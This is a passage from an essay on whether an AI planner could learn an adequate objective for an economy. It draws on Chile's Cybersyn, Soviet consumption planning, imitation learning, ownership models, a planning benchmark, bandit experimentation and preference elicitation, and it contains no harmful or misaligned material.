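Cybersyn's software only checked for departures from normal. It had no function to maximize, although the government wanted to raise production. Engineers visited each factory, drew a flow chart of its work, picked about five critical measurements, such as its use of energy or raw materials, and set an acceptable range for each. Another indicator, the share of workers absent that day, served as a measure of "social unease". Medina's *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación* (2014) reports that each firm was supposed to send its figures daily, and that reminding managers was a great source of frustration.

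The program compared each new figure with earlier ones to classify it as a passing oddity, a lasting jump or the start of a trend. Anything serious set off an alert. In Beer's design, the alert went first to the firm's manager, who had a fixed time to deal with it. If the trouble continued, the alert moved up to a committee for that industry, and then to the development corporation. Beer called setting these time limits "designing freedom", because a longer limit gave the firm more independence.

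A system of alerts doesn't need 12 billion weights, because nobody has to decide how many coats are worth a tonne of coal. But somebody still has to choose what to measure. If a factory stayed within all its ranges while making coats that nobody wanted, there would be no alert. Practice also differed from the design. Isaquino Benadof, one of the lead engineers, remembered that the results went straight to the development corporation's control room, without going to the managers first. The system was meant to protect the managers' independence, but it may have let the centre act on problems before the managers could.

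By May 1973, the system included more than a hundred nationalized industries, about 27 per cent of the total. An economic simulator, meant to let the government test policies before trying them, never got beyond the experimental stage. Its early results were disappointing, which the team blamed on delays in the national statistics. The system also had an operations room with seven chairs and a wall of screens, but the government never used it.

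The network proved most useful in a crisis that nobody had modelled. In October 1972, 40,000 truck owners went on strike and blocked roads across the country. Medina's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2012) describes how Flores set up emergency centres and linked them by telex, which carried about 2,000 messages a day. Officials used the messages to learn which roads were open and where fuel was running out, and to direct about 200 trucks whose drivers were still loyal to the government. People inside and outside the project agreed that the network helped the government survive.

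The messages mattered more here than the forecasting program. They let people report anything they thought important, including things for which no engineer had created a category. The system of five measurements did not allow this. The messaging was also a form of inquiry, carried out by people rather than a program, since officials asked questions to decide what to do next.

Beer then looked well beyond factories. He planned to put meters in a representative sample of homes so that people could register approval or disapproval of political speeches while watching them on television. The writer Evgeny Morozov, quoted in P2P Foundation's *Project Cyberfolk*, explains that viewers would turn a pointer on a dial running from extreme unhappiness to complete bliss. The existing television networks would carry the readings, which together would show the nation's happiness at any moment.

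Beer hoped the meters would make the government respond to the public instead of suppressing other opinions. They would have given Chile something closer to an objective than any count of factory output, but they would also have been easy to misuse. A minister who watched the dial during a speech would soon learn which promises moved it, whether or not people then got more to eat. And viewers could only react to what was on television, so the meters would not have measured opinion on a policy that no politician mentioned.

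The military coup of September 1973 ended the project. Medina concludes that nobody can say how the complete system would have affected Chile's revolution.

### Planning the consumer

Soviet planners had several ways of dealing with what people wanted, the mildest of which was to forecast it. In the 1960s, researchers at the Ministry of Trade used a British-made Elliott 503 computer at Gosplan, the state planning committee, to model what people would buy from 1968 to 1970. They expected demand to grow faster for other goods than for food.

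Such forecasts are harder in an economy with shortages. In the sales figures, a family that buys fish because the shop has no meat looks the same as a family that wants fish. A planner would have to ask people what they would have bought, or fill the shelves and see what they buy. Better statistical analysis of the old sales records might not be enough.

Planners could also decide what people ought to want. Soviet experts drew up "rational consumption norms" for how much food, clothing, footwear and household goods a person should have in a year. One norm for meat was about 82 kilograms, while official statistics put actual consumption in 1970 at about 48. The norm for potatoes was lower than the amount people ate.

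The norms were a sensible attempt to keep income and fashion out of the objective, and they gave planners a target without a survey of everyone's wishes. But when the economy can't meet them all, a list of desirable quantities doesn't show how much meat to give up for more shoes. The norms are also hard to test against people's own rankings. People may have eaten so many potatoes because they liked them or because they couldn't get meat, and they would have agreed with the experts only in the second case.

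Rationing kept consumption within the planned supply by limiting what each person could take. The Soviet Union rationed food in the early 1930s and again from 1941 to 1947, and many of its cities brought back coupons in the 1980s. During a famine or a war, rationing can be much fairer than letting prices rise, but it hides what people want. If everybody may have one kilogram of sugar, nearly everybody takes it, including those who would rather have had soap. Mises had imagined officials learning from the rates at which people swapped their coupons. But Soviet law often treated private resale as the crime of speculation, so the state punished some of the trades that planners could have learned from.

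The state also tried to change tastes. From 1932, Soviet canteens had a "fish day" to save meat, and the government revived the idea in 1976. In the late 1930s, the state used posters to encourage shoppers to try crab. Later, trade organizations advertised goods that were piling up unsold. The crab posters were influence in the strict sense because they were meant to make people want what the plan could supply, whereas fish days mostly removed a choice.

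It is hard to know how well any of this worked. Advertising can't have mattered much for goods that people already queued for, and a change in sales after a campaign could have many causes. Firms in market economies also advertised, usually far more. The Soviet examples show that a planner may find it easier to change what people want than to change the plan, but they don't show that planners do this more than anyone else with goods to get rid of.

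### Would a machine do the same?

The organizations in these cases did add inquiry and influence to their calculations, as the argument about an AI planner would predict, but people made those additions. No survey came from Kantorovich's multipliers, and the request for meters in Chilean living rooms came from Beer, not from the forecasting program. Beer believed in Allende's revolution and thought his own science could improve government, which are reasons no optimizer would share. By late 1972, he was describing a plan that he considered a hundred times larger than Cybersyn.

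Career and political motives could explain much of the rest. Flores became a minister after the telex network proved useful during the strike. Garbuzov had a ministry to defend, and the officials who kept the cement works open presumably had local interests in mind. A machine might have none of these motives. We therefore can't tell how much a planning office went beyond its calculations because its objective had gaps, and how much because its staff wanted influence, promotion or a better society.

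The programs stayed within their calculations because their designers gave them no means of doing anything else. A linear program from 1970 could not have drafted a questionnaire, however useful the answers would have been. This is poor evidence that a system would do the same if it could write to every household and had learned from experience which actions lead to better plans.

The histories are more useful on the parts of planning that involve the same people whether or not an AI does the calculation. Factory managers who supplied an AI with data would still have reasons to mislead it, and ministries could still ignore its advice. A government might remove the managers by automating the factories, but it would still need to measure what consumers want. The Soviet norms and the Chilean meters suggest that this was at least as hard as measuring steel.

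The Cosmos Institute essay tells the story of OGAS and draws a much stronger conclusion, that the fundamental obstacle to planning "was never processing power or data collection". That may be right, but OGAS can't support it. The network never carried any data, so nobody found out what would have gone wrong if it had.

None of the cases here is a fair historical test, which would compare two planning offices with similar staff and politics, one with a complete objective and the other with a vague one. The closest pair is the Plywood Trust, which had a fixed mixture of products, and Cybersyn in Chile, which had a vague goal. Beer wanted a dial in people's homes to measure public opinion, and Kantorovich needed nothing like it. But this difference can't be attributed to the objectives alone, because the trust was planning the work of eight machines, while Beer was trying to help govern a country,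 where someone would have needed to ask the public what it wanted even without a computer.

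## Can machine learning supply what people cannot state?

The methods of Kantorovich, Kornai and Beer could use a fact only after somebody had put it into words or numbers. Machine learning can sometimes skip that step, because a program can learn a pattern from recordings even if nobody has ever described the pattern. If this worked for everything a planner needs to know, people could supply even the knowledge they can't express, and a non-agentic optimizer could have an adequate objective after all.

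### Copying the baker

A bakery could use imitation learning to copy an experienced baker's skill. It would film the baker for a year and log the flour, the water and the room temperature. Engineers would then train a model with millions of adjustable numbers to predict, from the situation at each moment in the log, what the baker did next. They would work through the whole year this way, adjusting the numbers slightly after each wrong prediction to reduce the error. The finished model can choose how much water to add on a humid morning, although the baker never stated a rule and the engineers may not be able to find one among the numbers.

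The same procedure can be used for wants. If the log records shoppers and the goods in front of them, the model learns to predict what they will buy.

Language models may also be able to put a skill into words. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that these models can uncover tacit knowledge from examples of what experts do and help pass it on to novices. Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell is about what the baker can tell us, so it doesn't rule out working out the rest by watching the baker.

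The economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that this seriously weakens Hayek's case. They say AI makes written knowledge easier to reach, extracts know-how from traces of expert work, and finds patterns no person ever knew, such as those that predict protein shapes. A shopkeeper might once have been the only person who knew which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's head office can now get much of that knowledge from its sales data.

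### What the recordings leave out

Suppose flour from one mill needs 600 grams of water per kilogram and flour from another needs 700. The baker can feel the difference, but the log doesn't include which mill the flour came from. If each kind is used half the time, a model trained on the log to minimize squared error will predict 650 grams for every batch, which is wrong for both flours.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) studies this problem, in which the expert acts on something the records leave out. Data from earlier steps can partly solve it, and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes how a model can use that data. For example, if a delivery of flour lasts a week, the amount of water used yesterday reveals which mill supplied today's flour.

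Factors that even the expert doesn't notice can do more damage. Suppose the pressure in the bakery's tap varies from day to day. When it is high, the morning's dough comes out wet, and the baker's next pour is also larger than intended. The log shows wet dough followed by extra water, so a model that copies the log may learn to add water to dough that is already too wet. More recordings from the same bakery would reinforce this error.

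The same problem arises when a model infers what people want from what they buy. A family may buy little coal because its house is already warm or because it can't afford more. If the records don't distinguish the two cases, the model will predict the same low demand for both, and a planner that relies on the prediction will give the poor family too little coal to keep warm.

The essay from the Cosmos Institute uses this to argue that no amount of data would be enough. In its example, a bank manager meets a business owner who wants more time to repay a loan, and senses that something is wrong. She responds to his posture, the rhythm of his speech and how he seemed last time, without experiencing these as separate facts. Anyone training a model on such meetings would first have to decide what to record. They might keep the transcript and the accounts but leave out the handshake. A tacit judgement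 about what matters would then have shaped the data before training began.

I think this shows that recordings depend on human judgement, but it leaves open whether a model could do the manager's job. We can check whether the missing handshake mattered by seeing which borrowers repay. If the model predicts defaults as well as she does, it has enough data for that purpose, even if it uses a different method. A planner's objective is harder to check, because nothing equivalent to a default shows whether a coat should have had a weight of 4 or 5.

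People may also refuse to be recorded. In April 2026, Meta announced that a tool called the Model Capability Initiative would log its employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks to train AI models. The company said its models needed "real examples of how people actually use" computers. Toohey (2026) reports in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* that a petition against the tool gathered more than 1,500 signatures, and that Meta let staff pause the logging for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. By September, Meta had suspended the programme after protests and an internal leak of the collected data, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026).

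A pause button is a sensible protection, but people will presumably pause the logging when they are doing something private or embarrassing, so the gaps won't be random. A planner that recorded households would have gaps in its data on the wants that people least like to discuss.

### When should headquarters decide?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use a model of ownership to study what happens once local knowledge becomes transferable. In one of their examples, two managers each run a café and a headquarters can work with both. The parties first agree on who owns the cafés. Each party then puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they divide the value of what they produce. Ownership matters because an owner can produce more if the others leave, and so can expect a larger share.

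The division follows the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the parties could join. In a third of the orders, a manager joins last. In a sixth, the manager joins when only headquarters is there. In the other half, the manager joins before headquarters and has to produce alone, because the managers can't combine without headquarters.

The comparison depends on two numbers. The coordination gain, λ, is what a party's extra effort produces when headquarters directs both cafés, divided by what it produces when headquarters works with only one. Local autonomy, α, is what extra effort produces when a manager works alone with one café, divided by what it produces when the manager and headquarters work together with one café. If α is 0.2, extra effort produces a fifth as much without headquarters as with it.

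Suppose a little extra effort from a manager adds 1 when headquarters and one café are present. If the managers own their cafés, this effort earns them 1/6 from working with headquarters and α/2 from being able to work alone. If headquarters owns both cafés, the manager has nothing to work with alone, but the first term rises to λ/6. The payment when everyone is present is the same either way. Central ownership therefore gives managers a stronger incentive when

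λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α.

Owning everything never weakens headquarters' incentive, so this condition is enough for central ownership to produce more in total. With α = 0.2, the condition is that λ exceeds 1.6.

This calculation assumes that headquarters can use both cafés when only one manager is present. Hayek's argument is that it can't, because the absent manager's knowledge stays with that manager. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call knowledge alienable if its holder can transfer it to somebody else. If the knowledge is inalienable, the second café's ovens are useless without its manager, and the coordination gain disappears from the term. Central ownership then gives each manager 1/6, or about 0.17, while local ownership gives 1/6 + 0.1, or about 0.27, so the managers should own the cafés however large λ is.

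If AI can copy the managers' knowledge, it becomes alienable and the earlier condition applies again. Headquarters must also be able to process what it receives. With N managers, of whom headquarters can handle only K, central ownership wins if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

| Managers | Number that headquarters can process | λ must exceed (with α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 12.0 |
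| 100 | 50 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.2 |

If a headquarters can process only 10 of its 100 cafés, coordination would have to make effort twelve times as productive, which seems very unlikely. If AI lets it process all 100, coordination has to make effort just a little over 20 per cent more productive.

These figures show the direction of the effect better than its size. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership may also do better when they are not met. The model also keeps λ the same whether headquarters coordinates two cafés or a hundred, and nobody has measured λ for an economy.

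More importantly for a planner's objective, the model takes the value of output as given. When a café manager learns that the neighbourhood wants dumplings, this enters the model only as extra value to divide, which here is revenue. A planner for a whole economy can't use revenue as its objective, because it would be setting the prices itself. The model therefore gives good reason to expect AI to centralize decisions about means, but much less reason to expect it to find the right ends.

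Brynjolfsson and Hitzig partly recognize this. They write that machines may always struggle to learn human preferences perfectly, and that predictions work less well when tastes are highly idiosyncratic. They also mention rare cases with little data, though they expect this problem to shrink as systems learn from fewer examples. If everything else became predictable, unusual tastes would make up more of what a planner still didn't know.

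### Cookies and satellites

Large firms already plan centrally in ways that Hayek might have thought impractical. In the 1980s, a program at the headquarters of the chain Mrs. Fields Cookies sent each shop instructions on when to mix dough, which kinds to bake, whether to call in extra staff, and even when to hand out free samples to tempt customers. Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder, said that a manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan".

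Walmart did something similar on a far larger scale. In 1987 it began linking its stores to headquarters through a private satellite network, which let managers at headquarters see sales of each product as they happened. By 1991 a system called Retail Link was generating orders for individual stores, and central managers decided what each store would stock and how much of it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the four largest American retailers had less than 15 per cent of the market in the 1970s and have more than 40 per cent today.

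This is good evidence that one office can use local facts from thousands of places, but it does little to show whether the office could do without a market around it. Gmeiner and Harper, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation*, describe firms as nodes of planning within a market. Walmart doesn't have to work out how much towels matter compared with nappies, because shoppers pay for both and can go elsewhere. The people who sell it goods, lorries and land all quote prices. If all its shops stocked the wrong things, it would lose money to competitors.

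Gmeiner and Harper also point out that markets make many mistakes. About 40 per cent of new consumer products fail, and only about half of the American businesses founded in 2012 lasted five years. They argue that markets outperformed central planning because losses quickly shut down the failures. In a fully planned economy, political authorities would set the objective, and the planner would count something as a failure only if that objective penalized it.

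### A planner that always wins

A simulation can test how a planner does without a surrounding market. In the ten invented economies of the benchmark that Fernández Salguero examined, the planner's mean loss was 0.10, compared with 0.31 and 0.27 for the two markets. The planner also won in five further economies, in a hundred more that Fernández Salguero generated, and in five searches for conditions that would make it lose.

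So many consecutive wins could mean that planning is better, or that the program always favours the planner. Fernández Salguero found many reasons to suspect the second. Only the planner uses the table of which sector supplies which. It also receives a correction based on hidden local information, the kind Hayek thought a central planner would lack. Its estimates of demand are off by only about 3 per cent on average.

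The markets have an even more basic handicap. The program assigns 140 firms at random to 150 sectors, and in the world that Fernández Salguero inspected, 40.7 per cent of the sectors had no firms. No firm can move into an empty sector, although a sector with customers and no competitors is about the best opportunity a real entrepreneur could find.

The scoring also favours the planner. The benchmark treats the planner's total output as available to consumers, although industry uses some of it, such as the coal that goes to power stations and steelworks. It also fixes the planner's violations of people's rights at zero, whatever the planner does. In a simulated fuel crisis, the planner left about 8 per cent of essential demand unmet, compared with 78 per cent for the plain market, but only the planner had a rule that put essential goods first.

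Fernández Salguero proposes a fairer contest, in which both sides face the same technology, firms can enter new sectors, and an independent team designs some of the tests. That would be worth running, but it might still reveal little about objectives. The benchmark adds up eleven kinds of harm, from shortages to corruption, using weights drawn mostly at random. The planner won with every set of weights drawn, and if it wins whatever the weights are, the contest can't test whether it could find the right ones.

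### The argument over AI socialism

In August 2026, the Financial Times columnist Martin Sandbu suggested that AI could serve a socialist planned economy that was "never remotely realistic — until now", in an extract reproduced in INDEP's *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026). The economist Craig Pirrong replied angrily on his blog, Streetwise Professor, in *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*. He quotes Sandbu as saying that AI might go beyond prices altogether by predicting who wants, needs or can produce what, and at what cost.

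Pirrong's cleverest objection is that the plan would eliminate its own source of data. Sandbu expects AI to learn about preferences and technology by gathering prices from vast numbers of transactions. If AI decides who gets what, those transactions will never happen, so there will be no prices to gather.

How serious this is depends on what the planner replaces. If it hands out goods directly, it stops getting records of what people choose to buy. If people still spend money in shops, as in Lange's scheme, those records continue, and only the markets for steel and machines disappear. A planner could replace some of the prices from those markets with shadow prices. Pirrong is more convincing about financial markets, where traders have a reason to find out which investments will pay off. A planner that replaced those markets would lose that information.

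He also asks why AI would easily obtain information that firms struggle to get from their own staff. Firms use accounting systems and pay schemes to draw out some of what their employees know. His doubt seems right to me, and better learning doesn't remove the difficulty, because a worker who thinks of a quicker method and keeps quiet leaves nothing for a model to detect.

Pirrong's remark that "AI is bound by history" is less persuasive as a general rule, as his own example of electricity markets shows. Operators collect offers to supply power and bids to buy it, sometimes for periods as short as five minutes, and an optimization program calculates which power stations should run. The program doesn't need to predict what everyone wants from old data, because buyers and sellers keep submitting new bids and offers.

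The Cosmos Institute essay relies more on claims about what AI can't do. It accepts that cars now drive themselves, even though Polanyi used driving as an example of a skill that theory couldn't replace, but it says that a market is more like a social game than a road, and that AI "falters in complicated social reasoning games". The claim about games was doubtful by 2022, when Meta's program Cicero, which negotiates with people in ordinary language, ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league of the game Diplomacy. Diplomacy is much simpler than a market, but players win it largely by judging whom to trust.

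The essay adds that nothing in the current trajectory suggests we are close to systems that could replace markets. That claim needs checking against recent results, and some sceptics now concede a lot. The Dutch pension investor APG also rejects Sandbu's conclusion, but its *AI and the upside-down world* (2026) grants that AI reviews contracts and solves mathematical problems that had defeated researchers for decades. These successes don't settle the argument about planning, partly because people can't check a set of weights the way they can check a proof. But they do make it unwise to rest the case against an AI planner on tasks that are hard for AI.

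Kirzner's argument has held up better. He says a planner could have every fact about the economy and still miss what to do with it. His example is a mother who pays a salesman five dollars for a toy that calms her teething baby, then sees that it is only marbles in a clear container, which she could have put together at home for less than a dollar. She had all the facts but didn't act on them.

In one way an optimizer is better placed than the mother. If its list of possible products includes marbles in a container, it will evaluate them along with everything else. But the toy may not be on the list. Language models can suggest vast numbers of new combinations, so this part of the problem looks easier than it did when Kirzner was writing. The planner would still have to identify which suggestions parents would want, and the objective has no weight for any of them.

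The strongest sentence in the Cosmos essay would apply even to a perfect learner: "A reward function can't evaluate its own weights." In Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*, the economist Lynne Kiesling makes a related point by quoting Stephen Phelan: "Humans tell the AI what to care about." She concludes that AI can't perform economic calculation without human input. I agree, but a defender of a non-agentic planner can agree too, because the planner's objective is supposed to come from people. The question is whether recordings of people's ordinary behaviour provide enough of that input.

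### What ordinary records can supply

An adequate objective has to rank plans as the people affected would, and for familiar goods, purchase records can help a great deal. Suppose the weight on bread is 3. A household buys a coat when it costs as much as 1.2 units of bread, but in the same circumstances doesn't buy one when it costs as much as 1.5. The coat is therefore worth between 3.6 and 4.5 to that household. If every household were like this, the planner would know enough, because 60 bread and 20 coats is the best plan for any coat weight between 3 and 6. The planner could learn this from purchases recorded as prices happened to change, without a survey or a trial.

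Records are less useful for learning how much people value things they don't choose separately. Pirrong's example is the choice between leisure and goods, which he calls very personal and liable to change from day to day. Where people can pick their hours, payrolls give some evidence of how much they value rest, at least on average. But if everyone works a fixed week, people who want Fridays off look the same in the payrolls as people who don't. The same problem arises with clean air and safe streets, though house prices in different districts give some evidence of how much people value them.

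No set of records can determine how to weigh one person's wants against another's. Suppose a rich man pays 200 for his fifth coat and a poor woman can pay only 20 for her first. Even if a model predicts both purchases perfectly, somebody still has to decide which of them the planner should give the coat to.

An adequate objective must also stay right as goods and wants change. The planner can track gradual changes by continuing to collect records, and daily sales would show a shift in taste much sooner than any Soviet survey could. But its plans affect those records. Gmeiner and Harper warn that planning creates new data, so errors can spread through the feedback loop. If people want 20 coats and the planner mistakenly makes 18, the records will show that people took 18. If the planner bases next year's production on that figure, it will make 18 again.

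Records of skill may all become obsolete if no experienced people are left to renew them. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) models a firm whose experienced staff turn their know-how into a stock that AI tools can use, while new products, rules and technologies make that stock obsolete. If the firm lets the staff go, the stock decays towards zero. At a decay rate of 0.2 a year, a firm that had captured 90 per cent of its specialized tasks would have only about 33 per cent captured after five years.

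Similarly, in the model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), knowledge grows partly by extracting expertise from people as they work, so that source of growth ends when they stop. Replacing those experts may be hard, since novices pick up tacit skills largely by working alongside experts, as *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) explains. A planner that automated the bakeries would lose its supply of bakers to copy, though it might not need them if the machines learned to bake better than people do. It would still have the customers, on whom the objective depends.

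New goods are the hardest case. APG points out that consumers weren't clamouring for an iPhone in 2006. The Cosmos essay makes a similar point about the Walkman, which Sony launched in 1979 even though its surveys had repeatedly found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. The essay concludes that asking consumers more questions would never have led Sony to the Walkman.

That may be true of what they said, but Akio Morita, the co-founder who insisted on the product, had noticed people taking large stereos to the beach and listening to music in their cars. A model that learned from behaviour might have detected this too. The story is therefore better evidence against surveys than against learning from records of behaviour. Still, we remember Morita because he was right, and the high failure rate of new products suggests that firms often watch their customers and guess wrong. Before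 the launch, nobody could have told from the stereos on the beach whether his guess was right.

Passive records are least able to meet the condition of holding up under hard optimization. They cover the plans that people have lived under and similar ones, while an optimizer searches all possible plans. Suppose people have lived under one plan, which the model correctly values at 260, and 1,000 untried plans are each actually worth 250. The model's estimates for the untried plans are right on average, but each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10. The highest of the 1,000 estimates will typically be about 282. The optimizer will choose that plan for an estimated gain of 22, but people will lose 10. With a million untried plans, the highest estimate will be close to 300, and people will still lose 10.

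A cautious planner could protect people by subtracting 40 from its estimate for every untried plan. The best of the thousand would then score about 242, so the planner would stay with the plan worth 260. This takes only arithmetic and no inquiry. But the same rule would reject an untried plan that was really worth 290, unless the model overrated it by more than 10. The planner would never discover that mistake from its records, because they would contain only more years of the old plan.

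## Does learning what people want require the planner to experiment?

People can choose only from what they are offered, so a family whose local shops have never stocked heaters has never shown how much it would pay for one.

### What old choices reveal

*Preference Identification* (2018) proves that, under fairly general conditions, an observer who sees a person make enough choices between pairs of options can approximate that person's preferences to any desired accuracy. But sales records cover only some of those pairs.

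Suppose half the households in a country can get either a heater or a blanket, and 70 per cent of them take the heater. The other half can get either a coat or a blanket, and 60 per cent take the coat. The planner wants to know what share of all households would take a heater if they could choose among all three.

If a lottery decided which shop each household had, the share that likes heaters best is between 10 and 70 per cent. The upper limit is 70 because only 70 per cent prefer a heater to a blanket. At most 60 per cent prefer a coat to a blanket, so at least 10 per cent of all households prefer a heater to a blanket but not a coat to a blanket, and they must like heaters best. If a retailer instead sent heaters to the households it expected to want them, the share could be anything from 0 to 85 per cent, because the records then rule out only the 15 per cent of all households that chose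 a blanket over a heater.

*Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) shows how to calculate ranges like these in general, and notes that platforms and retailers often use predictions to decide which options to show to whom. Data from a million more sales at the same shops would not narrow either range. Unless the same plan is best throughout the range, somebody has to ask customers what they prefer or stock all three options.

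### One trial of a new good

Suppose a planner supplies a household with one of two goods in each of ten periods. The known good is worth 5 per period. The new one is worth 8 with probability 0.3 and 2 otherwise, so 3.8 on average, and one period of use would show which. If the planner optimizes each period separately, it compares 5 with 3.8 and supplies the known good. It learns nothing about the new good from this, so it makes the same choice in all ten periods.

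One trial yields 3.8 in expectation instead of 5, a loss of 1.2. With probability 0.3 it reveals a good worth 3 more per period, which adds 27 over the nine remaining periods. The expected gain from this is 0.3 × 27 = 8.1, so the trial has a net expected gain of 6.9.

| Policy | Expected total over ten periods |
|---|---|
| Never offer the new good | 50 |
| Offer it once, then keep the better good | 56.9 |
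| Know its value from the start | 59 |

If the objective adds up the scores from all ten periods, and later choices can depend on earlier results, the highest-scoring plan begins with a trial. A planner that only maximizes this objective will therefore choose a trial to improve its later plans, which is inquiry, even if nobody built curiosity into it. To prevent this, its designers would have to make it shortsighted or have it fix its choices for all ten periods in advance.

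Even a planner that experiments as well as possible may not learn which good the household prefers. With these numbers, the trial is worthwhile only if the new good has more than a 1 in 11 chance of being better. If the chance is 1 in 20, the best ten-period plan leaves it out, and the household sometimes goes without a good it would have preferred. *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* (2012) describes the same problem for shops, where a seller whose pricing policy is the best possible on average may still stop learning before it knows the true demand.

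Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, prove when an optimizer that never experiments will keep choosing a worse option. The optimizer starts with a little data on every option and always picks the one that currently looks best. It can fail if there is a "decoy", which is a false belief about the options' values that makes the wrong option look best but is correct about that option's value. If the new good is really worth 8, the belief that it is worth 2 is a decoy. The true and false beliefs both value the known good at 5, so experience with the known good can't show which belief is correct.

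When the optimizer considers only a finite list of possible accounts, a decoy gives it some chance, possibly tiny, of making the wrong choice forever. Its mistakes become rare if there is no decoy. There would be none if, for example, the planner knew that the values of the two goods added up to 13, because learning that one was worth 5 would show that the other was worth 8.

Differences between people can also make a deliberate trial unnecessary. Suppose the new good is a heater, and it is worth 2 more in cold towns whether it turns out well or badly. Its average value there is then 5.8, so even a shortsighted planner would send heaters to the cold towns, and the results would reveal their value everywhere else. Slivkins and colleagues find that this approach works when people are varied enough and a linear formula connects their wants. This approach almost always fails if the planner can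 assume only that similar cases have similar values. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (2017) offers a compromise called Greedy-First, which experiments only when necessary.

### How much do people have to say?

A planner could also ask people what they want, and economists have worked out how much people would have to tell it. In the 1970s, work by Leonid Hurwicz and Mount and Reiter's *The Informational Size of Message Spaces* (1974) turned Hayek's claim about prices into a theorem about the size of messages. If somebody announces a list of prices and a trade for each person, people accept if their own trade is the best they can afford at those prices. They can judge this without knowing anything about anyone else. If everyone accepts, the result is efficient, meaning no change could help one person without hurting another.

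*The Competitive Allocation Process Is Informationally Efficient Uniquely* (Jordan 1982) gives the size of this message as K(L − 1) numbers for K people and L goods. The message contains L − 1 relative prices, plus L − 1 quantities for every person except one. Each person's budget determines their quantity of the remaining good, and the omitted person's trade is whatever makes the totals balance. For 1,000 people and 100 goods, that is 99,000 numbers. No other method that meets the theorem's conditions can use fewer.

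The theorem's conditions are fairly strict. Preferences must be convex, which roughly means that people like a mixture of two bundles at least as much as the worse of the two. The theorem also needs a continuity condition, because without one a method could encode many numbers in the digits of a single number. Walker's *On the informational size of message spaces* shows that the result holds under some definitions of informational efficiency, including the one Walker considers best, but fails under others. Segal (2006) makes clear that the theorem is about checking that an allocation is efficient, so somebody still has to find the right prices.

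A planner also needs more than efficiency, because an efficient allocation can still leave nearly everything to one person. Jordan compares the market's message with the message needed by a planner that maximizes a particular measure of social welfare while leaving nobody worse off than before. The planner's message takes at least KL numbers, or 100,000 in the example, which is only one more per person than the market's. Reiter and Reichelstein (1988) find in *Game Forms with Minimal Message Spaces* that a method generally needs larger messages if it must also give people a reason to follow its rules.

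A planner can need far more information when goods come in whole units and people care about combinations, such as a lamp and the bulb that fits it. Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, study how to divide such items among people who may value every bundle differently. Three items make 7 possible bundles, and 30 make more than a billion. Any method that always finds the division with the greatest total value needs, in the worst case, at least as much communication as a full description of one person's wants. This is true even if everyone is honest and the method skips questions that earlier answers have made unnecessary.

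Settling for a good division instead of the best one doesn't help much. With two people, giving everything to whoever values the whole lot more always achieves at least half the greatest possible total value. Guaranteeing more than half still takes a number of messages that grows exponentially with the number of items.

The problem is much easier if somebody knows beforehand what kind of wants people have. If the goods are substitutes, so that a higher price for one never reduces demand for another, one price per item is enough. If all the items are identical, a close approximation takes very little communication. These exceptions matter because the theorem covers every possible set of wants, including ones that no real population has.

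The theorem applies to markets as much as to planners, so it can't show that markets are better. But it means no census can cover every combination of goods, so somebody has to choose which combinations to ask about.

### A machine that is unsure of its objective

Assistance games are a formal way to make a machine choose its own questions. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes them as games in which a person and a machine act in the same environment and share one reward. The reward depends on facts that only the person knows at the start, such as what kind of house they want to build. The machine assigns a probability to each possibility and updates it after seeing what the person does.

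Information is valuable in such a game because the machine's score depends on what the person wants. In the example with the new good, a question that always got a correct answer would raise the expected total from 50 to 59. The machine should therefore ask it if asking takes less than 9 from that total, and should prefer it to a trial if asking takes less than 2.1. If the machine instead treated its objective as settled, and was certain that the new good was worth exactly 3.8, it would have no reason to ask or run a trial, because neither would raise the expected total.

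Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in the building game Minecraft, where there were more than 10^400 possible houses. In simulations, a model of a human player working alone completed about 71 per cent of a house, using 200 actions to place and remove blocks. With the assistant, it completed about 80 per cent and used 158. The assistant also significantly reduced the number of actions real players took.

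This assistant could not ask questions, so it learned by building and watching. In one case it made the walls too high, and when the player removed one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. A more standard training method produced an assistant that built almost nothing, because its early guesses were usually wrong and lost it points. That second assistant had much the same problem as a planner that never offers a new good.

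An economy is very different from one player with one house in mind, because somebody would first have to combine everyone's wants into a single reward.

### Language models as interviewers

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to conversation. Its assistant, REVOIR, lists what a user might mean and estimates how much the user's answer to a question would improve its next action. It asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In a test with household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model the researchers had trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. In another test, when users could easily correct a wrong answer, REVOIR often didn't ask first.

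Language models can also make better use of what people have already said. In *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), simulated students each wrote a paragraph describing which university courses they wanted. A language model then answered questions on each student's behalf, such as which of two timetables the student would prefer. The students got courses worth 19.3 per cent more to them than those they got by filling in a form. The best earlier system achieved a gain of 14.2 per cent and needed each student to answer 20 questions.

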